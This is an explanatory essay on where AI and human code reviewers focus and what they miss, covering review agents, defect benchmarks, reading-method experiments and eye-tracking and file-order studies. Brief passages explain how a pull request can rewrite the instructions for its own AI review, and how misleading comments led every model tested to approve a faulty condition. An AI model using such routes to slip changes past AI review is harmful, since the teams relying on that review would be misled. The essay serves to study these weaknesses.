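# Where AI code reviewers spend their attention and what they systematically miss

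## Code review, scrutiny and risk

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The practice began in the 1970s as formal inspection, in which engineers with prescribed roles read the code and then met to discuss it. Most teams now use a less formal process in which the author uploads the change to a shared website, and one or two colleagues read it and leave comments when they have time. Language models now do much of this reading too, often on code that other language models wrote.

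### What a reviewer sees and does

The unit of work is the pull request, a set of code changes that the author submits for review before anyone merges it. It has a title, a description, often a link to the bug report behind the change, and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed in each file. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends reviewing the files one at a time, commenting on particular lines and marking each file as viewed. The reviewer can also open the rest of the repository (the project's files and their history) or run the program. At the end, the reviewer chooses to comment, approve or request changes.

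A review agent is a language model that reviews code and can open files, search and run commands. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the prompt, tools and context. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,800 review tasks. Each agent gets the pull request's title, description and code change, along with a copy of the repository and its history from before the change. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. It runs commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, and then lists its findings with the most severe first.

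Commercial products vary this approach. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against what the code does, and the service posts those that pass as comments on the relevant lines. It doesn't approve or block changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced in March that Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, fetches related code as it needs it. Copilot also leaves only comments by default. But administrators can now switch on Copilot approvals, still in public preview, which count towards a repository's required approvals as a colleague's would, so a change could meet the requirement without a person having read it.

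Anthropic says the average review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes, and GitHub estimates that a Copilot review costs between five cents and five dollars, depending on the effort level. An agent has a limited number of turns and tokens, so it matters where it uses them.

### Kinds of defect

A defect is a fault in code that can cause wrong behaviour or make later changes harder. Defects that can cause wrong behaviour are bugs, which researchers call functional defects. What they call maintainability (or "evolvability") defects only make later changes harder.

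Human code review tends to find more maintainability defects than functional ones. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that Microsoft teams reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their reviews were less about defects than they expected. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* classified 388 defects from industrial reviews and 371 from student reviews, and 75% had no effect on the software's visible functionality. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports about the same 75:25 split in over 1,400 changes from two open-source projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, with 75.9% of its reviews concerning function. I would not rely on this contrast, because the human studies count problems found or fixed, while the CodeRabbit study counts what the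 tool posted.

The imbalance is at least partly deliberate, since Anthropic's service by default looks for bugs that would break production and not for formatting problems or missing tests.

Defects also differ in how much code a reviewer must connect to see them. Suppose a pull request changes one line of a web application:

```diff
  # sessions.py
  def find_session(token):
-     return sessions[token]       # raises KeyError if the token is unknown
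+     return sessions.get(token)   # returns None if the token is unknown
```

The new line is ordinary Python, and its comment is accurate. Elsewhere in the repository sits a file that the pull request does not touch:

```python
  # admin.py
  def is_logged_in(token):
      try:
          find_session(token)
          return True
      except KeyError:
          return False
```

This function relied on the error, so without the error it returns `True` for every token, including one an attacker made up. Neither file looks wrong when read alone. This is a non-local defect, which a reviewer can see only by connecting code in several places, unlike a local defect, which is visible in the changed lines.

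Non-local defects are fairly common. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source part were visible in the diff, compared with 22.8% in the part drawn from two large company repositories. The remaining bugs form a slightly wider category than non-local defects, because they include some that a reviewer could confirm only by running the program or by knowing the project's conventions.

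An omission defect is the absence of necessary code, such as a permission check or error handling, so the reviewer has no faulty line to look at. The categories overlap. The login bug above is functional and non-local, and it could also be called an omission because the pull request lacks a matching edit to `admin.py`.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the known defects that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real defects. If a change has ten known defects and a reviewer posts eight comments, six that each identify a different known defect and two that are wrong, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/8. A reviewer can usually trade precision for recall by flagging more possible defects.

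Both numbers depend on who drew up the list of defects. Many earlier benchmarks took human review comments as the list, and Yang and colleagues object that an agent then loses marks for a valid finding that the human missed. They used bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, one to a task, and measured "recall@k", the share of tasks in which that bug appears among the agent's top k findings. (The best agent reached 71.9% with k set at five.)

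A single recall figure does not show where the missed defects are. Two reviewers can each find 70% of the defects, with one missing small faults scattered through the code and the other missing every defect in the login code. Telling them apart requires measuring the detection rate separately for each region of interest, such as a file, a function or a position in the diff.

### Four things called attention

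It is natural to ask what an AI reviewer pays attention to, and the word then covers four different things.

- Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes each token, it computes weights that set how much that token draws on the others. It does this many times over, in many layers.
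- The context is the text that the harness places before the model: the diff, the description, any instructions, and the contents of files that the agent has opened.
- The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, including which files it opened and what it ran.
- The code that changes the verdict is whatever code, when an experimenter alters it and leaves the rest alone, makes the review come out differently.

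An AI reviewer can only assess what is in its context. Copilot does not review changes to logs, SVG images, or dependency files such as `package.json`. The person submitting a change also controls some of the context. GitHub notes that Copilot reads a repository's custom instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. Models can also fail to use text that is in their context. For example, a model can be given all of `admin.py` and still miss the significance of the `except` clause.

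Opening a file is weak evidence that an agent understands the code, though it is better evidence of attention. In the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, agents opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug 56.2% of the time.

Attention weights are hard to interpret as a measure of what an AI reviewer focuses on, even though they seem the most direct one. A large weight shows that information passed from one token to another at one point in the network, but the model may have been checking the code or only keeping track of a variable's name. The model may also use a token that gets little weight, because later tokens can carry information about it. For example, the model may draw on an `except` clause through a token that comes after it.

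Finally, an experimenter can test what influences the verdict by changing the code and running the review again. This shows what affected the verdict, but text can affect it without the reviewer having checked anything. In one task from Selenium, a browser-automation project, every model endorsed a faulty condition. Yang and colleagues trace this to a code comment and a pull-request description that both presented the intended behaviour as fact, although the code did not implement it. Conversely, an agent may test a function carefully, find it sound, and give the same verdict it would have given without looking.

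Scrutiny is the checking a reviewer gives a piece of code, as seen in what the reviewer opens, reasons about, tests or comments on. It is closest to the trajectory, and an observer always has to infer it from several imperfect signs.

### Salience, novelty and risk

Google's guide for reviewers tells them to look at every line assigned to them, but says that some code deserves more careful scrutiny and that deciding which is "a judgment call". The problem lies in which features of the code lead reviewers to scrutinize it more carefully.

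Salience is how much a piece of code stands out, regardless of how dangerous it is. Very long functions, strange variable names and comments in capitals are all salient. Novelty is one source of salience. Code can be novel because it is new in this change or because it is unlike code that the model saw in training. The line `return sessions.get(token)` is novel only in the first sense, since it is very ordinary Python.

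Risk is the probability that code holds a defect multiplied by the harm the defect would do. Say a new reporting page has a 20% chance of holding a defect that would cost one hour of work, while a small edit to the login code has a 1% chance of holding one that would cost a thousand. The risks are 0.2 and 10 hours, so the login edit carries fifty times the risk although it is far less likely to be faulty. (The harm that escapes review then depends on how much of this risk sits where the reviewer's recall is low.)

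The central question about AI reviewers is whether they focus on risky code or merely on code that stands out. Ordinary observation will not settle this, because the two are often the same. New code and tangled code do go wrong, so a reviewer drawn only to conspicuous code would look competent on most days. The difference shows when a dangerous change is inconspicuous, as in the login example, where the change is one dull line and the damage happens in a file outside the diff. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a real case in which its reviewer flagged a one-line edit to a production service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The case shows that AI reviewers can catch such changes, but because the vendor chose the example, it is not evidence of how often they do.

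A diff already directs any reviewer to new lines. The viewer in Review Board, another review tool, shows only a few unchanged lines around each modification, according to its manual, *Reviewing Code (Diffs)*. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes keyboard shortcuts in Google's in-house tool that jump from one modified section to the next. In *Reviewer Guidance*, Microsoft tells people to read every changed line, and to open the whole file if they lack the context to understand a change. This focus is sensible, since a bug that a change introduces has to involve the change somehow. But a reviewer that spends most of its effort on new lines may have no preference for novelty and may just be reading what the tool shows it. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to hold the format of the diff fixed and vary something else, or look at where the reviewer goes after reading the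 diff.

Vendors also set their own rules for how much effort each review gets. Anthropic's service gives large or complex changes more agents and a deeper read, and trivial ones a lightweight pass. Size is easy to measure and probably correlates with risk to some degree, but under that rule the login change might get only the lightweight pass.

### Why the question matters now

Kerner's *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...* (November 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. Forty-seven per cent said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Many of these organisations also use human review, since 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review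 most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Forty-five per cent named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck, but this figure calls for some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and gains from the impression that human review cannot keep up.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can now give a full agentic review to pull requests that Copilot's own coding agent opens. It also removed the size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

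In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This verification catches false alarms but not bugs the tool missed. Those bugs come to light mainly when they cause trouble in production, and only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach production.

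## Experiments on methods of reading code for defects

Since the 1970s, researchers have written sets of instructions, called reading methods, for people who inspect software, and have run experiments to see whether following them helps people find more defects. Some of these methods have reappeared in AI review. For example, Anthropic's service has each agent look for a different class of problem, an arrangement that researchers were testing on people in the 1990s.

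### From the meeting to the individual reader

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected designs and code. A team of about four (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) first hears an overview of the program. Each member then studies it alone, and the team meets for at most two hours. At the meeting one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. When another member points out an error, the moderator writes it down and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it. Afterwards the author fixes the errors, and the moderator checks that every issue is resolved.

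Fagan expected inspectors to find the errors in the meeting. They prepared beforehand in order to understand the program, and although they sometimes noticed flagrant errors while preparing, they found far more together. In one application of 4,439 statements, written at the insurer Aetna, inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found 8 more per thousand, and six months of use revealed none, so Fagan put the detection rate at 82%. This rate is recall, calculated only from errors that were eventually found.

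Other researchers came to doubt that the inspection meeting found most of the defects. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) cite a study of 50 industrial design inspections in which only about 5% of the defects first came up at the meeting. They also cite an experiment with graduate students in which the new defects found at meetings were roughly offset by defects that readers had noted while preparing but never reported. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, another 1997 study found that meetings were neither more nor less effective than having the same people work separately.

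Porter and colleagues' own data give more support to meetings. They followed 88 inspections of new C++ code at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, over 18 months, and 30% of the defects first came up when the team met. People reading alone found the other 70%. Some of the disagreement with Fagan probably comes from the instructions, since IBM's inspectors prepared by learning the program, while Lucent's prepared by looking for defects. If people reading alone find most of the defects, their method of reading matters.

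### Five reading methods

In ad hoc reading, the reader gets the code without instructions and relies on skill and habit, which may still be quite systematic. Most people who review pull requests work this way, since modern code review seldom uses the formal reading methods (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022, *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*).

Checklist-based reading supplies a list of questions about common defects. Fagan's sample checklist for code includes questions about whether each test checks the right condition and whether the program correctly processes everything that a call returns. Fagan recommended basing such lists on errors found in earlier inspections and directing inspectors to the "high-occurrence, high-cost error types". This is close to ranking by risk, although it ranks kinds of error rather than places in the code. A checklist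 usually doesn't specify how to apply it. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, note that one reader may check the whole program against one question at a time, while another reads the program first and then answers all the questions.

Scenario-based reading also gives readers a procedure. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) gave each reader steps for finding one class of fault, such as missing functionality, and assigned other classes to their teammates.

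In perspective-based reading, each reader takes a role, such as tester, designer or user, and does some of that role's work. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a tester who reads a requirements document (a statement of what the software should do) by considering how to derive test cases from it. If the tester cannot tell what result a test should give, the document is probably incomplete or ambiguous.

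Usage-based reading starts from use cases, which are step-by-step accounts of what a user does, such as placing an order. Someone first ranks the use cases by their importance to users. The reader then traces them through the document in that order, so if time runs out, the least important ones go unchecked. None of the other four methods orders the reading by priority.

### One function, two readers

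Suppose a shop's website uses this function to show the average rating of a product:

```python
def average_rating(db, product):
    """Mean rating of a product, leaving out withdrawn ratings (None)."""
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT rating FROM reviews WHERE product = '" + product + "'"
    ).fetchall()
    total = sum(r for (r,) in rows if r is not None)
    return total / len(rows)
```

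A checklist reader goes through the function with questions such as these:

- Does the program build a database query by pasting in text from outside? It does, so a visitor who controls the text in `product` could rewrite the query. This is an SQL injection, a well-known security defect.
- Can a divisor be zero? It can, if the product has no reviews.
- Does the program use any variable before giving it a value? It does not.

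The reader can answer all three questions from the form of the code, without thinking much about what the function is for. The list may also include the question of whether the calculation is correct, but that question gives the reader no way to find out.

A reader in the tester's role makes up an example instead, such as a product with three ratings: 4, 2 and one that its author has withdrawn. According to the function's description, withdrawn ratings should be left out, so the average should be 3. Tracing the code, the tester gets a total of 6, then sees that the function divides it by `len(rows)`, which still counts the withdrawn rating, and so returns 2.

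The tester may also find the division by zero by trying a product with no reviews. The injection is easier to miss, because the query works normally unless a product name contains an apostrophe. The checklist reader can easily miss the wrong average, because every line looks reasonable and no question on the list requires working out a result. The injection could do much more harm than the wrong average, so finding the wrong average would not make the tester the better reviewer.

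### Results on requirements and designs

Most of the evidence for scenarios and roles comes from experiments on documents written before the code. In the experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, graduate students inspected requirements, and those with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than those with a checklist or no method. Students with a checklist did no better than those with no method.

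In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili et al., 1996), professional developers at NASA read requirements documents first in their usual way and then in an assigned role. Teams whose members had roles covered significantly more of the defects. *On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (Daun, Brings and Weyer, 2017) lists two replications that support this result and a separate experiment in which 50 trained students found more errors in requirements by reading from perspectives than by using checklists.

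Results on design documents are mixed. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, review several experiments on designs drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. In one experiment, practitioners found more defects with perspectives than with a checklist, but in another, students found nearly the same share with perspectives (69%) as with a checklist (70%).

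Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin (2003), in *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, had readers inspect a design and counted the faults most critical to users separately from the rest. Usage-based readers found more of the critical faults than checklist readers did, and found them faster. This is the most useful result of the group for judging whether scrutiny follows risk, because a single count of all faults would give a misspelt label the same weight as a lost order.

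The content of the instructions may matter as much as their form. Villamizar and colleagues ran three trials with 56 novice engineers looking for security defects in requirements. For each feature, their method selects the relevant security requirements from a standard list. Readers using it did better than readers given the whole list or readers assigned security-minded roles.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to code. Requirements documents are written in prose, which can seem complete until someone tries to derive a test from it. Code is definite, so a reader can trace what it does without taking a role. A tester also needs a statement of what the program should do. In the rating example, the function's description provided this, and without it the tester could not have known whether 2 or 3 was right.

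### Results on code

Experiments on code have mostly compared a checklist with no method, and the checklist often makes little difference. Broccia and colleagues report a study of first-year software engineering students in which a checklist guided the review but did not significantly improve defect detection. In the largest test, Hatton (2008) analysed 308 inspections by engineers working in industry and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them (*Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*).

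Akinola and Osofisan also report no significant difference, but their data suggest that students did worse with a checklist. Twenty final-year students inspected a 156-line Java program for matrix arithmetic, in which the researchers had placed 18 errors. Ten students had a checklist and ten did not. Individual scores averaged 46% without the checklist and 33% with it, a difference that would be significant in a standard t-test on the twenty scores (p is about 0.005). The published analysis instead sorted the students into four notional teams for each method, which left far fewer data points.

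However, students with the checklist spent 42 minutes on average and those without it 59, so the two groups found errors at almost the same rate per minute. The checklist therefore did not necessarily make anyone a worse reader. Students who had it may have stopped sooner because reaching the end of a list made them feel finished. With only ten students in each group, the checklist group may also have happened to contain faster workers.

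Non-local defects are a harder test of any reading method, because the reader has to know which other code to look at. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003), in *The development and evaluation of three diverse techniques for object-oriented code inspection*, studied this problem in object-oriented programs, which divide their work among many small units that call one another. They had already concluded in *Further investigations into the development and evaluation of reading techniques* that frequent non-local references were one of the main obstacles to inspecting such programs. Their readers were third-year computer science students with at least two years' programming experience, who inspected Java at about 100 lines an hour, according to *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*. That speed is comparable to published industrial rates.

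Dunsmore and colleagues compared three methods. One group used a checklist the researchers had adapted to the problems of object-oriented code. Another read systematically, following references between units and writing a short description of what each piece did. The third group traced use cases through the program. The checklist readers found the most defects. The other two methods also had strengths, so the researchers recommended combining methods and always including the checklist.

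This does not necessarily contradict Hatton's result, because an adapted checklist, unlike a general one, can include questions that direct readers to the relevant code elsewhere. In the earlier login example, a question such as "If this function now returns something different, does every caller still handle it?" would send the reader from `find_session` to the function in `admin.py` that relied on the old error. A systematic reader might miss the problem by following calls only from the changed function to the code it uses, since the problem is in code that uses the changed function.

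Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues brought the comparison up to date with diffs and a web-based review tool. They analysed results from 67 professional Java developers, most of whom did not regularly review code. Each developer reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. One group had no guidance and another had an 18-item checklist. The third had a "guided checklist", in which the tool put the same questions one step at a time and highlighted the class or method that each question concerned. The average share of defects found was very low:

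| Change | Defects | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large A | 9 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B | 10 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

The researchers conclude that they cannot claim a strong relationship between guidance and performance, but they see signs that the guided checklist helped with the small change and the plain checklist helped with change B. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that step-by-step guidance does not help in a complex task because it restricts the reviewer's own approach.

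That may be true, but these data support it only weakly. On a change with ten defects, an improvement from 1.2% to 4.0% means that the average reader found about 0.4 defects instead of 0.12. Twelve regression comparisons tested a form of guidance against no guidance across the three changes, and two were significant at the usual 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time. Many participants were also tired, since 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day.

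### What a checklist leaves out, and what a second reader adds

The standard objection to checklists is that they narrow the search. Akinola and Osofisan explain that people write the questions from past defects, so readers who follow them may not look for unrecorded types and may miss whole classes of defect. For example, the checklist used on the rating function did not cover wrong averages.

A checklist could plausibly make readers miss defects that it doesn't cover, but few of these experiments could have detected this effect. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues made sure that every defect in their code changes had at least one related question on the checklist. This gave the checklist a fair chance to help, but left no unlisted defects for readers to miss. The best evidence is against the effect. In the 1995 experiment on requirements, readers with scenarios were better at finding the faults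 that their scenarios targeted, and no worse than other readers at finding the rest. A direct test on code would seed some defects that the list covers and some that it doesn't, then compare recall on each kind between readers with and without the list.

Defenders of focused reading reply that the method should be judged by what the whole team finds. Readers with different roles may together find more defects than several people who all look for everything, because one can catch what another misses. How much a second reader adds depends on how many of the same defects both readers find. If each finds half of the defects, together they will find between half, when they find the same ones, and all, when they find none in common. If their misses are independent, they will find three-quarters on average.

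Human readers seem to differ a good deal in what they find, even without instructions. Hatton's engineers found 53% of the faults on average when working alone. Pairs found 76%, close to the 78% expected if the two engineers missed faults independently. At Lucent, where reviewers had neither roles nor checklists, Porter and colleagues found that inspectors often reported completely different sets of defects.

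Still, adding reviewers did not reliably increase the number of defects found. Porter and colleagues randomly assigned inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers, and had a second team repeat some of the inspections. Neither team size nor a second inspection made a significant overall difference to detection, although the researchers stopped using single reviewers in a single session because they seemed ineffective. They could measure only defects found per thousand lines, since nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The NASA experiment is a better test of roles because it compared teams of equal size, and the teams with different roles performed better. But the team results were pooled from the lists of people who had read alone, and those people read requirements rather than code.

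Dividing the work also has a drawback. When every reviewer looks for every kind of defect, one may notice what another overlooks. Porter and colleagues suggest that practitioners rarely adopt methods with separate responsibilities because they think it too risky to give up this redundancy and have reviewers concentrate on narrow issues that may not be present. A role can also have gaps, just as a checklist can. In one of the security roles that Villamizar and colleagues tested, the reader took the part of an attacker and answered questions about cryptography, authentication and data validation. A reader who kept strictly to those questions would have had no reason to look for a way to overload the server.

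## Where human reviewers look and comment

When reviewers have no checklist or assigned role, where they look depends on their habits and on how the tool presents the code. Eye trackers record this directly, but only for a few people at a time. Larger studies rely on reviewers' comments, which are a much less direct sign of what they checked.

### What draws the eye

A reader's eyes rest briefly on one spot (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Researchers usually take a long total fixation time on a piece of code to mean that the reader is working on it, and short saccades to mean close reading rather than skimming.

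*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that identifies which line of code a reviewer is looking at. Five people used it to review six programs. They tended to look over the whole file first, a pattern the researchers call the scan. The same team reports in *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance* that reviewers who spent too little time on the scan took longer on average to find defects. The scan may help reviewers decide where to look next, but with only five people, the better reviewers may also have happened to scan for longer.

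*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) summarises several eye-tracking studies showing that some kinds of code get more attention than others. Abid and colleagues found that programmers looked most often and longest at calls to other functions, followed by control flow, such as `if` statements, and method signatures, which give a function's name and inputs. Rodeghero and colleagues found that signatures got the most attention. Al Madi and colleagues found that programmers' eyes rested longer on long or rare words.

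These habits would help in the earlier login example, where the changed line contains a call and the `except` clause it breaks is control flow, but only if the reviewer opened the second file. The programmers in the studies by Abid and Rodeghero were also summarising code, not looking for bugs. Someone explaining a function needs its name and calls, but someone looking for a bug may need to notice that a comparison uses `>` instead of `>=`.

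Longer looks at rare words may seem to show that salience attracts scrutiny, but rare words also simply take longer to read. An experiment by Park and colleagues points the same way. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, report that the correctness of the code made no difference to Park's review times, while less deeply nested code drew shorter fixations. This isn't surprising, since readers cannot know in advance which code is wrong, but it means that long looks are a poor guide to where the bugs are. Looking does seem to matter once a reader reaches the right place: Khojah and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation between time spent on buggy code and the number of bugs found. (Gaze is a human measure, and Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a language model on eye-tracking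 data to bring its attention weights closer to it.)

### Code labelled as AI-written

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe a language model wrote it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each segment carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without the label.

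Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line segment, but made little difference on very short segments. The length of participants' eye jumps did not change. The researchers conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed.

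Participants may have spent some of the extra time looking at highlighted code or comparing the code with the prompt, rather than because they distrusted AI. The label came with coloured highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. A label naming a human colleague and their assigned task would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers placed faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them, so we don't know whether looking longer helped anyone find faults.

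### The same bug in the first file and the last

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's place in the list affects whether reviewers find a bug in it. Their 106 participants, most of them software developers, each reviewed a change to five short Java files. The first file contained one bug and the last contained a different one, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

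One bug was in a function that sets discounts, simplified here:

```java
// Members at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off.
if (level > 2 && level < 5) {
    discount = 0.10;
}
```

The comment includes level 2, but the condition leaves it out. This is a corner-case bug, a mistake at the edge of a range. The other bug was a missing `break` statement in a list of shipping rates, so the program applied the British rate and then the default rate on top.

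| Bug | Found when in first file | Found when in last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case bug when its file came last instead of first. The odds, which are the number of reviewers who found the bug divided by the number who missed it, fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The probability of finding the bug fell by less, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of 41%.

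Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) states that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The correct figure for the corner-case bug is 69%, and the 64% figure is close to it only by coincidence. The 64% figure does not apply to the missing `break`.

The effect for the missing `break` was smaller and not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, but have to compare the discount code with its comment to find the other bug. One participant who found the missing `break` said they check for it in every such list out of habit. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that order matters for one bug and not the other. Both effects went in the same direction, and a difference this large between them could easily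 arise by chance (p ≈ 0.25, calculated from the counts in the table).

The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This is consistent with reviewers tiring or losing interest, although a file can be on screen while nobody is reading it. Most participants did not think a file's position had affected them. Researchers can also swap the order of files when testing a language model.

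Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files lower in the alphabetical list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because files at the top of the list may differ in other ways from files at the bottom.

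Reviewers do not always follow the order of the file list. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them the reviewer went back up the list at least once. About a fifth of these reviewers commented on the files with the largest changes first. They may have done so because large changes have more places for a bug, or because they are the easiest to notice.

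### Whether more bugs survive in later files

If reviewers check later files less carefully, more bugs should get past them in those files. Rahman and colleagues tested this on 756,814 file changes in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a message containing a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". The share of buggy files rose from 56.7% at position 1 to 61.5% at position 30.

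Reviewers' attention may not explain this rise, for several reasons. Overall, 57.5% of the files count as buggy, far too many to assume that each had a bug a reviewer should have caught. A later fix may repair a fault that was there before the reviewed change, or respond to a new requirement. The researchers checked a sample of commit messages by hand and found the keyword labels accurate, but this shows only that the commits were fixes, not that the previous review had missed anything. They also left out files that nobody changed again, so the data over-represents files that are often repaired.

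A file's alphabetical position is also related to its type. In many Java projects, the main program is in `src/main` and its tests are in `src/test`, so the tests come later. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they kept only program files, but those include tests. They acknowledge that they did not control for a file's complexity or how often people change it, both of which help predict faults.

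File position is also confounded with pull request size. Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth, so the headline comparison is partly between pull requests in general and very large ones. In the same data, the share of buggy files varies with size, from above 60% for pull requests with two or three files to 35.1% for those with ten and above 59% for the largest group. The drop at ten files is so steep that it may come from an unusual batch of changes.

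A file's position in the list is very weakly correlated with later bugs (0.022) and accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. Order could have a small effect, but these data cannot separate it from other explanations. A better test would follow the same file through several pull requests, since its position changes depending on which other files are in the list.

### Why comments are a poor measure of scrutiny

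Rahman and colleagues also found that files later counted as buggy had 12% higher odds of having received a comment than other files, or 17% higher after adjusting for the size of the pull request. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and conclude that visible review activity does not necessarily prevent defects.

However, reviewers probably comment more on difficult code, which is also more likely to need fixing later. Their comments could have prevented many bugs in these files and still left them with more than the easier files had. If anything, the result is weak evidence that reviewers comment more on riskier code. Research on review coverage is more favourable to review. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites work showing that components with a high share of reviewed changes tend to need fewer fixes after release.

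Comments also become sparser as pull requests grow. In the model that Rahman and colleagues fitted, each extra file cuts the odds that any one file receives a comment by about 8.7%, so a file in a twelve-file pull request has about 60% lower odds than a file in a two-file one. The researchers interpret this as reviewers giving each file less attention. That may well happen, but large pull requests also tend to include repetitive edits, such as renaming a function everywhere, and one comment can deal with all of them. Fregnan and colleagues read 100 pull requests and found eight in which a reviewer used one comment to cover several similar problems.

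A missing comment is also ambiguous because a reviewer who checks a function carefully and finds nothing wrong usually writes nothing. And many comments involve little checking of what the code does. Excluding false alarms, maintainability problems made up 77% of the defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded in industrial reviews and 85% in student reviews. In the industrial reviews, 55% of the maintainability defects concerned structure, such as code in the wrong place, about a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and about a tenth concerned layout. A file with ten comments about variable names may therefore have been checked less thoroughly for bugs than a file with no comments.

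These comments can still be worth making. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which adding features took 28% longer in the less maintainable of two systems that did the same thing.

The mix of reported problems also doesn't show that reviewers are bad at finding bugs. Developers had already tested the code, which would have removed many of the bugs but few of the maintainability problems. A reviewer who found every remaining bug might still report mostly maintainability problems. Mäntylä and Lassenius did not measure what share of the remaining bugs reviewers found.

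### Whether one comment leads reviewers to similar bugs

On most platforms, reviewers can see earlier comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether such a comment helps reviewers find more bugs of the same type, and whether it distracts them from other types. Each of the 85 developers reviewed one of two Java changes, each with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. For about half the developers, a comment already pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

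In one change, each bug made a function crash when given an empty value (`null`). Java developers seldom check for this in review because they expect the calling code to prevent it. Of the developers who saw the comment, 13 of 21 found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. Spadini and colleagues describe this as 12 times more likely, but that is again a ratio of odds. The probability of finding the bug was about five times as high for those who saw the comment.

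In the other change, both bugs were corner cases, which reviewers normally look for anyway. The comment made no significant difference here, as 10 of 22 developers found the second bug with it and 8 of 25 without it. The researchers conclude that a comment reminds reviewers of problems they would otherwise not consider.

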